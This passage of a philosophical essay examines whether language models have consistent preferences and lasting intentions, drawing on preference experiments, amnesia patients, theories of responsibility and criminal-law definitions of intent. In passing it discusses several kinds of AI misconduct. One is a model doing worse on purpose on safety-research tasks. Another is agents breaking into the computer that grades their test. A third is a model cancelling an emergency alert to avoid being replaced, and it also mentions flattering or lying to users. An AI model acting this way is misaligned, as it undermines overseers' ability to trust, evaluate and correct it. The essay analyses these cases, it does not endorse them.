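Models may also prefer some outcomes to others without being told to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated each question with the options swapped, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

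They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a stable average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time and y the rest, so its choices can vary even when its preference is stable.

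Larger models' choices fitted a single order of preference better than smaller models' choices did. For example, they rarely formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three options formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

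Other researchers found that small changes to the questions could change the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large survey questions from studies of public opinion around the world. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Forced choices can also make a weak preference look firm, and Khan and colleagues report that some of Mazeika and colleagues' findings disappeared for a model that was free to say it was indifferent.

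At least one newer model is steadier. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for features of a hotel room, then repeated the test with reworded questions. The amounts changed little for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more for GPT-4o, and so much for Llama 3.3 70B that some were negative, as if it would pay to avoid a view. But newer models don't pass every test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a description of what a person likes and asked them to judge priced items for that person. The judgments did not fit a single set of dollar values. However, a model can fail this test because it is unsure what someone else wants, even if its own preferences are consistent.

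If a model's preference disappears when the options are swapped, it is hard to believe that the model had it. But this is a reason to doubt only that preference, and the same model may hold others that stay the same however the question is worded.

### Can a next-word predictor have consistent preferences?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that a language model will have circular preferences because it is built to predict the next word. When asked to choose, it gives the answer most likely to follow the question, rather than working out how good each option is and picking the best, as an agent would.

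Suppose that a model is unsure how to rank three options and spreads its probability over four rankings:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then C, then A | 0.2 |
| C, then A, then B | 0.2 |
| C, then B, then A | 0.2 |

A comes before B in the first and third rankings, which have a total probability of 0.6, so a model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B. B comes before C with the same probability, and so does C before A, so the model will also choose B over C and C over A. If it starts with A, it will pay £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. It then has A again and is £3 poorer. The choices of a committee of five that votes on two options at a time can form the same cycle.

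An agent that gave each option a single value would avoid this, because a ranking by value can't form a cycle. If a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, each option averages 2 points, so the agent wouldn't pay for any of the swaps.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model's most likely answers are 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for "A or B", though the last should be 70 percent. Someone could then sell the model a bet that pays $100 on A for $30 and another on B for $40, and buy the same kind of bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The model would lose $40 whatever happened.

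The argument assumes that a model's probabilities are consistent with the meaning of the questions, and that the model is uncertain enough. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, it would decide every comparison, and the model's preferences would not form a circle. Goldstein argues that training pushes models towards uncertainty, because spreading probability is the most accurate way to predict varied text. But Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that circles are rare in practice, at least for the largest models they tested.

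Arghal and colleagues found that once their model had written out its reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so most of the uncertainty was in what reasoning it would write. A model that chose by assigning each option a value and comparing them could be consistent throughout one conversation but might assign different values in the next. Goldstein accepts that the argument is mainly about separate conversations, and that a single conversation might count as an agent even if the underlying model did not.

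Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that language models can't be *ideally* rational. Goldstein thinks this may put the models below the level of coherence that beliefs and desires require, but people also make circular choices in experiments. Someone who can't consistently rank three holiday destinations may still want a holiday and book one.

### Work that depends on what it is for

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The rankings they fitted predicted 94 percent of the choices they had set aside for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who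 didn't know the outcome compared pairs of texts, one written for an outcome the model ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low.

The judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were urged to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting text 77 percent of the time, so the models could have written better. The rankings therefore don't seem to be goals, meaning outcomes that behaviour is organised to bring about, at least in this setting. But a professional translator might do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, so the result doesn't show that the models have no preferences.

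The purpose of the work did matter when it was harmful. The judges preferred texts written for a harmful cause over texts written for no cause only 40.5 percent of the time.

Suppose a model completes 16 percent of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions present the work as research on AI capabilities, but only 10 percent on matched tasks presented as safety research. An effect like this could easily be mistaken for random variation.

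An observer who mixed equal numbers of both kinds of task would see the model succeed about 13 percent of the time, for no obvious reason. Even an observer who knew the framing could say little about a single item, since the model fails most of them either way. But over 1,000 items of each kind, that observer would expect about 160 successes under one framing and 100 under the other. If the framing made no difference and the items were independent, a gap of 30 or more would appear only about one time in twenty.

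Such a gap wouldn't prove that the model intended to do less, because its training might have given it more practice with tasks described in the first way. But a clerk who was slower with files he disapproved of would leave a similar record, and his manager might think he was careless until somebody sorted the files by subject.

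## Whether one lasting mind is needed

The clerk who was slow with some files was one man with one memory, so his manager could ask him about the delays the next day. A language model that showed the same pattern over a thousand sessions would, by default, remember nothing from one session to the next. According to step 2, a being has intentions only if it has a stable mind that lasts over time, so such a model would have none. But some people have also lost much of what normally connects one day of their lives to the next, and we can test step 2 on them first.

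### K.C. and tomorrow

In 1981 a man known as K.C. suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident. The damage included his hippocampus, which people need to remember their experiences. Afterwards he could not recall any event as something he had lived through, though he still knew facts about his life, such as that he had once visited New Orleans. He couldn't picture his future either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room. H.M., another famous patient, answered the same question in 1992 with "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

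Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, dispute the view, often repeated, that such patients are trapped in the present, partly because of how K.C. made choices. In one test, he chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one, of $100 or $2,000, after a delay of up to ten years. He would wait for a later reward if it was big enough, whereas someone trapped in the present should nearly always take the early money. Delay also reduced the value of a reward for him about as much as it did for 18 people without amnesia, whereas someone with no sense of time should always take the larger sum. Three other patients with amnesia also chose much as healthy people do.

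Other results are less favourable. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a later study in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined spending a future reward, while patients with amnesia did not. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports on a gambling task in which players learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best in the long run. Patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the good decks, even when they could choose again immediately. Yet they showed the small changes in sweating that come with anticipating and receiving a reward, so they seem to have cared about winning even though they could not learn which decks to choose.

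Choosing a later reward takes only a few seconds, so K.C.'s choices show that he valued the future but don't show that he could carry out a long plan. He could keep Tulving's question in mind for 15 seconds, and presumably he could intend to make a cup of tea and then make it. He would have needed outside help to keep an intention to phone his brother-in-law the following Thursday. If so, amnesia greatly reduced how long he could keep an intention without help, but it did not prevent him from having intentions.

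### Values in dementia

Alzheimer's disease usually damages much more than memory for events. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that carers should follow the wishes a patient expressed before developing dementia, even if the patient now seems to want something else. He argued this partly because he thought such patients can no longer have "critical interests", interests in living a life one thinks worthwhile and not just a pleasant one. He thought these interests require a sense of one's life as a whole.

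Jaworska (1999) replies in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that many patients can still value things, and that valuing doesn't require this sense of a whole life. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who merely wants a cigarette might be glad to lose the desire, but someone who values helping others would think it a loss to stop caring about them. People also tend to judge themselves by whether they live up to their values. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B., a former academic with Alzheimer's, who took part in a psychologist's research and regarded it as serious scientific work, unlike the games at his day centre.

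Jaworska accepts that a patient may need help to act on such values. A man with dementia might badly want a new truck and not see that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which matters more to him. His family can point this out, and if he still insists, they may have to stop him for the sake of what he values. They would be doing some of the planning for him, but the concern for the grandchildren would still be his. This is a problem for step 2, because his mind is neither stable nor able to keep track of a plan, and it still makes sense to ask what he is trying to achieve.

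### Unity with and without a story

Kennett and Matthews (2003), in *The Unity and disunity of agency*, defend something closer to step 2. They argue that effective agency requires unity of purpose at any one time, so that people can settle conflicts among their motives. It also requires unity over time, because many actions make sense only as part of a longer project. Parents, teachers and engineers have to see themselves as having continuing duties. They think that someone who could fill no such role would have a life that lacked something of value. They also discuss dissociation, which can divide a person's memories and purposes so severely that the person acts almost like several people.

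Their later essay "Normative Agency" adds that people unify themselves over time by adopting reasons for what they do, and that an important source of these reasons is what would best continue their life story. Westlund (2009), in *(Book 1) Narrative Identity and Moral Identity*, reports that the essay supports this with cases of dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct identities take turns controlling one person's behaviour. Gerrans and Kennett (2017), in *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, argue similarly that people who can't "feel the future" are impaired as agents, to varying degrees.

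Suppose a woman with the disorder enrols on a nursing course in one state and throws away the college's letters in another. She has a goal in each state, to be a nurse in the first and to be rid of the letters in the second. Her problem, which is serious, is that she has no purpose that governs both. Kennett and Matthews also describe unity as something people rationally strive for, and nobody could strive for it if having any aim required having it already. Their arguments support a conclusion about being an *effective* or responsible agent, which is weaker than step 2.

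Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, denies that a good life needs even the feeling of continuing over time. "Diachronic" people, in Strawson's terms, naturally think of their present self as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. "Episodic" people have little or no such sense, though they know they are the same human being as before. Strawson claims to be Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing towards him, but doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. He thinks that Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan are Episodic too, and that such people can love, keep friends and learn from the past as well as anyone else. For example, musicians' past practice shapes their playing even if they don't remember any of the sessions.

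Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, complains that philosophers have accepted this on the basis of one man's report about himself and his interpretation of mostly dead writers. People who lose their sense of a continuing story after a trauma, or who have borderline personality disorder, often feel empty and struggle to make decisions. Taylor argues that an Episodic life would also lack integrity. The complaint about evidence is fair, but Taylor admits that the clinical cases don't show what must always happen, and the patients' other troubles might explain both the lost story and the difficulty in deciding.

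Step 2 depends largely on whether unity means steady conduct or a feeling. A man can pay into a pension every month for thirty years without feeling that the old man who draws it will be him. Strawson lacks this feeling, yet he mentions in a footnote a book he hopes to write, which is a long-term plan. So even if Kennett and Matthews are right that responsible people need projects that hold together over time, people may be able to have such projects without the feeling.

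### Goals that outlast their holders

Bratman's cyclist stuck a note to his handlebars so that he would remember the bookshop. K.C. could have used notes this way for almost everything, and his goal of phoning on Thursday would then have survived even though he forgot it. A note carries a goal only because someone will read it and act on it, and it has no desires of its own.

The person who carries out a written goal need not be the one who wrote it. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped in the sixteenth century with the front unfinished, and started again in 1842. They completed it in 1880 with the help of a medieval drawing of the façade. Nobody involved in 1248 was alive when work stopped or when it resumed, and for nearly three centuries in between hardly anyone was building. The goal was recognisably the same when people took it up again, though it would be a stretch to say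 that it existed in the drawing all that time. Institutions can usually pass on a goal without such a long gap. For example, a charity can spend a century trying to eradicate a disease while all its staff and trustees change.

A mind can also outlast its goals. A man with an excellent memory may take up the violin, beekeeping and Portuguese in a single year and drop each within a month. Step 2 conflates how long a goal lasts with how long its bearer (whoever or whatever has the goal) lasts, and the two can differ.

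People can adopt a plan they find in a note even if they don't remember making it. One might object that the plan isn't really their own. John Christman argues, according to Westlund, that without autobiographical memory people can't identify with their earlier plans in the way that autonomous action requires. If you read "ring the plumber" in your own handwriting and don't remember a leak, it may well feel like taking orders from a stranger. But you can look under the sink, find the puddle and decide that ringing the plumber is a good idea. A new employee who takes over a colleague's unfinished work does much the same and soon has the goal of finishing it.

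Lasting identity matters more when we ask who should answer for past acts. Even here, Sebo (2015) argues in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* that people could be complicit in those acts, or liable for them, without being the same agent who committed them, much as one person can share responsibility for what another did.

### What the goal would belong to

With a person there is normally no doubt about who has the goal. With a language model there are at least four candidates.

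| Candidate | How long it lasts | How steady it is |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Until the developer replaces or deletes them, often months or years | The numbers stay the same, but the behaviour they produce varies with the prompt |
| One session | Minutes, hours or sometimes days | Often steady on a single task, with some drift and occasional breakdowns |
| The character the model presents | As long as the text sustains it, though it can return in other sessions | Depends on training and instructions, and a new prompt may replace it |
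| An agent with stored memory | As long as someone keeps the notes and runs a model on them | Depends on what the notes contain and how each new session uses them |

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the most durable candidate in ordinary use. But they do nothing between sessions, and thousands of sessions can use them at once. Goldstein and Levinstein compare what the weights store to a person's standing beliefs, such as your belief about where you were born, which you hold even while thinking about lunch. The model's activations, its temporary internal activity as it processes text, would be more like current thoughts.

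Grace Helton has argued that a real believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it. On this view, what a model's weights store would not count as belief, because the weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the text it is given. For example, it often does a task better after seeing a few examples. It can therefore change its mind within a session. Even if it loses what it learned when the session ends, people forget things too.

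K.C.'s accident changed his personality from rather wild to calm and quiet. Craver and colleagues report that he described his new personality correctly, despite remembering none of the experiences in which he had shown it. Something in his brain kept his character steady and let him know what it was like without memories of particular days. A model's weights might likewise produce the same preferences in every session. The comparison is limited because K.C. had one body and one life, while a model's sessions can run side by side without access to one another.

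The third candidate comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. In their example, the game of twenty questions, an honest player thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot may say that it has thought of one without having settled on anything. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each will fit all the earlier answers. They conclude that the model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and that each new sentence narrows the range.

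On this view, Sydney's threat belonged to a character, perhaps the menacing computer of many stories, and the network behind it wanted nothing from Lazar. That may be right about Sydney. But Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds also point out that a chatbot playing a part can have real effects if it can send emails or spend money. If a model playing a burglar finds an unlocked window, climbs back in after being thrown out, and takes the silver, its behaviour is organised around getting the silver, whatever we say about the network. The twenty-questions example also depends on how the system works. If a model writes "teapot" in notes that stay in its context, it can settle on a teapot for the rest of the game.

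An agent with stored memory could outlast its model's weights, because a company can load the same notes into a newer model. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this and found that an older model's record was enough to make some newer models continue that model's drift.

### The threat from instability

If changing a few words in a prompt can change the goal a model seems to have, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein credit this point to Shanahan and others, and call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They raise it mainly against interpretationism, which requires goals to explain behaviour. But they think it is also a problem for those who take goals to be inner states, because a state that doesn't steadily guide behaviour across different prompts may not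 count as a belief or desire.

Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of goals. In one experiment with games about dividing money, GPT-3 proposed more generous splits if it had earlier played the recipient. More recent coding agents break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their approach when something fails, behavior that is naturally described in terms of beliefs and plans. But Goldstein and Levinstein also note that the user sets the agent's goal and that nothing carries over to a new session.

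Neither point seems decisive. When a customer asks a plumber to mend a particular tap, the customer sets the goal, but the plumber still has it. Starting each session without memories of earlier ones limits how long a goal can last without notes, as amnesia did for K.C., but coding agents often finish long tasks within one session.

Raphaël Millière (2025) raises a third worry in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*. He argues that current training gives models shallow dispositions to behave well, not an ability to reason about what to do when norms conflict. A model may tend both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a cleverly worded request can set one tendency against the other. A person in that position can stop and think about which matters more, but according to Millière, a model mostly follows whichever tendency the prompt favours. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model's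 early training, later training, developer's instructions and user's requests all influence its behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority.

A patchwork of this kind would make a model hard to predict where the influences conflict, but the model could still have goals where they agree. When the developer, the user and the training all favour fixing a bug, Millière's argument is consistent with the model pursuing the fix for hours. Many people also have no settled ranking of honesty against kindness, and whether they tell a friend the truth about her new haircut may depend on how she phrases the question.

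### A new agent for every session

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. The first is that, although the model as a whole is unstable, each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Suppose you ask for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday. On this view, Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry and wants to beat you, and it plays well enough that this desire best explains its moves.

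This could make goals too easy to attribute, because if we may posit a new agent whenever behaviour changes, no amount of disorder would count against having goals. A wandering drunk, for example, would be a series of very brief agents, one of which wanted to step left and the next to step right.

Dennett's test of whether a pattern shortens the description gives a way to limit this. Suppose that an observer names a session's goal from a list of 1,000 equally likely ones, which takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. At each step the model has two options and picks the one that serves the goal 80 percent of the time. Knowing the goal then saves the observer

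1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

per choice, where H is the uncertainty that remains. Naming the goal pays for itself after about 10/0.28 ≈ 36 choices, and over a session of 200 choices it saves about 46 bits overall. An observer who announced a new agent every ten choices would spend 10 bits each time to save 2.8. So the reply is reasonable for a long game of chess or a day of coding, and unreasonable for an agent that lasts one sentence, unless it behaves much more consistently or the observer can tell its goal in advance.

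If the reply is right, behaviour should be steadier within a session than between sessions, and a session's goal should survive obstacles. When a model loses its goal halfway through, as in the meltdowns on Vending-Bench, counting the rest of the run as a new session would only hide the failure.

### One goal under many behaviours

The second reply is that the model is stable after all. A waiter who wants to please his customers may recommend the steak to one table and the lentils to another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's varied answers might similarly all serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If the model tells two people opposite things, it may believe what it told one of them and be lying to the other.

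"Pleasing the user" can explain almost anything after the event. Even when the model argues, one can say it expected the user to enjoy an argument. The reply is only useful if it rules out some behaviour, which should at least include large changes unrelated to what the user would like. Khan and colleagues produced such changes by reversing the order of survey answers, and it is hard to see why these would please anyone more. Some instability therefore remains even if the model does try to please people.

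A better test would put the supposed goal in conflict with the goal of each task. Researchers could run many sessions of chess, poetry feedback and code review with the same model. In half the sessions of each kind, the user would mention that bad news would ruin an already bad day, without asking for special treatment. If the model has one underlying goal of pleasing the user, it should then lose at chess more often, overpraise weak poems and approve faulty code. If each session is a separate agent that aims only to do its own task, the remark should make little difference to the chess, and any effects on the other tasks should follow no common pattern.

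General training in politeness might produce the same results, so evidence from inside the model could help. If a single internal state represents the user's approval in all three tasks, suppressing it should change the model's behaviour in all three, much as suppressing "rabbit" changed the line of verse. On the second reply, a model that praises a bad poem should also represent the poem as bad, since otherwise the praise was a mistake and not a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein propose studying how a model's strategies in games change with the prompt, which would measure how much instability there is to explain.

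The tests may show that both replies are partly right. A taxi driver wants to earn a living, and for the next twenty minutes also wants to get a passenger to the station. The second goal depends on the first, but the driver still has it, and will take a side street if the main road is blocked. Similarly, a model could have a general tendency to please people that produces a different goal in each session.

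Many AI sessions can also share a goal without being parts of one lasting mind. Suppose hundreds of AI agents, each in its own session, break into the computer that marks their test, and nearly all of them then search for the scoring rules. An investigator could reasonably say that the agents wanted to learn how the test was scored without finding a single mind that held this goal throughout, just as a historian can say what the builders of a cathedral wanted.

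## What blame, law and moral concern each require

Even if the investigator is right that the agents broke into the computer to learn how their test was scored, we still don't know whether anyone should blame the agents, whether a court should treat the break-in as intentional, or whether stopping the agents harmed them. Step 1 of the argument concerns intentions "in a morally relevant sense", which could refer to any of these questions. The answers can differ even for the same being. Nobody blames a newborn baby, but nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to hurt one. Philosophers call the baby a moral patient, whose interests count for their own sake, but not a moral agent, whom others can hold responsible.

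### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and responds to reasons. We can test the second condition by keeping the process the same and changing the reasons. Suppose a thief takes a wallet in a café but would have left it alone if a policeman had been sitting at the next table. The process that led to the theft responds to reasons. A man with an irresistible compulsion to steal would have taken the wallet even with the policeman there.

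Fischer and Ravizza are stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. The reasons a person recognises must form a pattern that others can understand. Someone who refused to pay £1,000 for a concert ticket because it was too expensive, but saw no objection to paying £2,000, would not meet this requirement. The process that produces the person's action only has to lead them to act on the reasons they recognise in some possible situation. Otherwise, people who often give in to temptation could never be blameworthy for it.

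So an agent can respond to reasons and still be erratic. Suppose one language model refuses 5 percent of ordinary questions about medicines and 65 percent of questions from users who mention a plan to poison someone. A second model refuses 35 percent of both. If users ask equal numbers of each kind, both models refuse 35 percent of questions overall, but only the first model's refusals depend on whether there is a reason to refuse.

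Alfred Mele thinks Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for acting on reasons is too weak. He describes an agoraphobic man who misses his daughter's wedding next door because he can't bring himself to leave the house, though he would leave if it were on fire. The man can act on at least one reason to go outside, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. If Mele is right, blame requires somewhat more control than Fischer and Ravizza say, which gives step 1 some support. But to be blameworthy, the man would need enough control to have been able to go to the wedding, not a record of carrying out his plans.

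Step 2 gets some support from the condition that the process be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people meet this condition by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for blame. This normally happens as they grow up, so a responsible agent needs some history.

### The wanton

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug and want to stay off it. The first wants to act on the desire to stay off it, and feels defeated when he takes the drug instead. The second doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a wanton, and counts small children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons too.

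A wanton can behave very steadily. The wanton addict might take the drug at six every evening for twenty years, while the unwilling addict resists on Monday, gives in on Tuesday and resists again on Thursday. Frankfurt also allows that a wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, so a wanton could reliably carry out elaborate plans. If a being must care about its own motives to be a proper target of blame, steady behavior does not show that it meets that condition.

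Gary Watson objected that wanting one desire to win is just another desire, and that a person could be equally indifferent to which of these higher desires won. He thought what matters is whether people act on their values, meaning what they judge worth doing. This may explain the difference between the addicts better, but it doesn't make steadiness any more important, since people can act against their values every day.

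### Why sampling is not choosing

Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it, a property Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C on a freezing day is broken but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and concludes that they can't be responsible for anything.

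Keshet argues that when a model answers "yes" once and "no" the next time, it has merely drawn from a list of probabilities, and that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. A user might mistake this random sampling for choice, thinking the model weighed the options and changed its mind. Keshet's point seems right, but by the same standard, the model's words would mean no more to it if an engineer made it give the same answer every time.

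Inconsistency matters more in Keshet's reply to the objection that models can reason about morality. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. People do this too, but Keshet's complaint is that the model can't reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. That complaint would also apply to a model that defended promises every time. So Keshet's conclusion depends on the claim about meaning and ownership, and the instability of models is at most a symptom.

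One reply comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is a good answer to someone who would credit Block's machine with a mind, but most functionalists also care about how a system works inside. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning, but this just restates the disagreement, because functionalists think the right organisation gives states their meaning.

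Dennett rejects the distinction between intrinsic and borrowed meaning. He imagines a vending machine built to detect American quarters that is moved to Panama and used to detect a local coin of the same size. The inner state that signaled a quarter now signals the Panamanian coin, because the machine has a new job. Dennett thinks human brain states also got their meaning from the jobs that natural selection gave them. If he is right, human meaning is borrowed too, and we don't usually conclude from this that humans can't be responsible.

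Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with sampling used only afterwards. That fits the first stage of training, but developers then commonly train reasoning models on their own sampled attempts, reinforcing the ones that succeed. A follower of Dretske could say that this second stage gives meaning to a model's inner states, much as learning to press the lever gave meaning to the rat's inner states. This wouldn't settle whether the model regards its actions as its own.

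Some engineers use "commitment" in a much weaker sense. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, an intention is a record of a target, its priority, the conditions for keeping and ending it, and the kinds of behaviour it permits. A programmer could write such a record and make it as durable as they liked. Keshet would presumably say that the record didn't commit the system to anything, because it had no meaning for the system.

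### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal lawyers define intent more precisely. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four degrees of fault. Suppose a campaigner blows up a factory that uses child labour, and the explosion kills the night guard.

- If she set off the bomb in order to kill him, she killed him purposely.
- If she would have preferred him to live but was practically certain that he would die, she killed him knowingly. D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* uses this version as its example of knowledge.
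- If she knew there was a substantial risk that someone was inside and went ahead anyway, she killed him recklessly.
- If the risk never occurred to her but should have, she killed him negligently.

The Code defines "intentionally" simply as "purposely". None of the definitions requires her to be good with explosives or to have held the aim for long.

Under California's jury instructions, murder requires a state of mind such as an intent to kill, formed before the fatal act, but not "the passage of any particular period of time", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM 2025 Supplement* (2025). For first-degree murder, prosecutors often have to prove premeditation, which means that the killer weighed up the decision. The council's *Criminal Jury Instructions* (2026) states that a rash decision is not enough, but that a person can reach a cold and calculated one quickly.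 A Massachusetts judgment published by Justia quotes an earlier ruling that premeditation may take "days, hours, or even seconds", provided that the thinking comes first, then the decision, then the killing.

A murderer's purpose does not have to last. In New South Wales, the Judicial Commission's suggested jury direction concerns the killer's state of mind at the time of the fatal act, so a man who pushes his rival off a roof to kill him has committed murder even if he regrets it while the rival is still falling. A purpose can also be conditional. Under the Model Penal Code, a robber who plans to shoot the cashier only if she reaches for the alarm normally counts as having the purpose of killing her.

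Under these rules, inconsistency would be a poor defence for the models in the Kyle test. A man who murders his rival is still guilty if he passed up an earlier chance to kill him. Similarly, if a court could treat a model as having purposes, and the model cancelled the emergency alert to avoid replacement, it wouldn't help that the same model left the alert alone in four runs out of ten.

The law does excuse some disordered behaviour. The *Model Penal Code* requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes, convulsions and any other movement that the person's effort or determination did not produce. If the woman with the faulty nerves broke a vase, she would have committed no crime, because her movements have nothing to do with what she is trying to do. Their unpredictability is not what excuses her, since the law also excuses a knee-jerk reflex, which a doctor can predict almost perfectly.

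### Treating an AI's conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay propose that courts should sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. They argue that intent in law has always been partly a tool for assigning responsibility. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

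Gervais and Nay want courts to consider five factors:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Only the second is close to what steps 1 and 2 require, and the fourth may count against an erratic system. If nobody can work out why a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, requiring proof that a particular person intended it could leave the patient without a remedy. Gervais and Nay suggest that in such cases courts could accept weaker evidence, or draw conclusions against a company that can't explain its system.

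To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay had an AI agent build a small web server while they introduced faults such as missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it finished most often when all the faults occurred at once, apparently because it then abandoned its approach and tried something quite different. Sometimes it wrote complete, working code that the faults prevented it from running. Gervais and Nay compare this to an attempted crime, which can still be intentional even if the plan couldn't have succeeded.

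The absence of switches in 50 trials is not conclusive. If the agent's true rate of switching goals were nearly 6 percent, that many trials would still produce no switches about one time in twenty. The faults also only made the goal harder to reach, whereas the emails about profits in Arike and colleagues' investment test offered the agent another goal.

Gervais and Nay don't want courts to punish the AI. They think punishment makes sense only for something that others can meaningfully blame and sanction, and that an AI agent could avoid it by reappearing in another form. Responsibility would stay with the people who build, deploy and use the system, much as employers answer for what their employees do at work. A company that knows its agent will keep finding new ways to reach a goal may be reckless to use it in a dangerous setting without safeguards. Courts already make owners pay for harm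 done by their animals without deciding what the animals intended.

Other lawyers would give intention a smaller or larger role. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the people responsible for the programs mainly by whether those people took reasonable care. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch tentatively suggest that an AI could show a criminal disregard for the law. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports that they would define an AI's intent starting from Bratman's theory. If courts did the same, stability could become part of the legal test for machines, although it isn't part of the test for people.

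### A score for intention

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators would give the system 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), temporal commitment and coherence. Two of these scales measure how well the system keeps a goal.

| Points | Purpose: keeping a goal under distraction | Temporal commitment: keeping a goal over time |
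|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no goal and only reacts | Abandons tasks immediately |
| 1 | Can restate its goal but is easily diverted | Persists for two or three steps |
| 2 | Keeps its goal within one context or a short task | Is reliable on tasks of medium length |
| 3 | Keeps its goal despite moderate disruption | Keeps long-term plans under mild disruption |
| 4 | Has robust goals that carry over to new contexts | Keeps going despite heavy noise or deliberate interference |

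The average of the five scores determines the level. An average below 1 is level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6.

A system can therefore reach a high level without being very persistent. With full marks on the other four scales and 2 for temporal commitment, it averages 18/5 = 3.6 and reaches level 4. Even with 0 for temporal commitment, it would average 3.2 and reach level 3, though a system that drops every task immediately could hardly get full marks for purpose. On this test, persistence raises a system's score but isn't required for having intentions.

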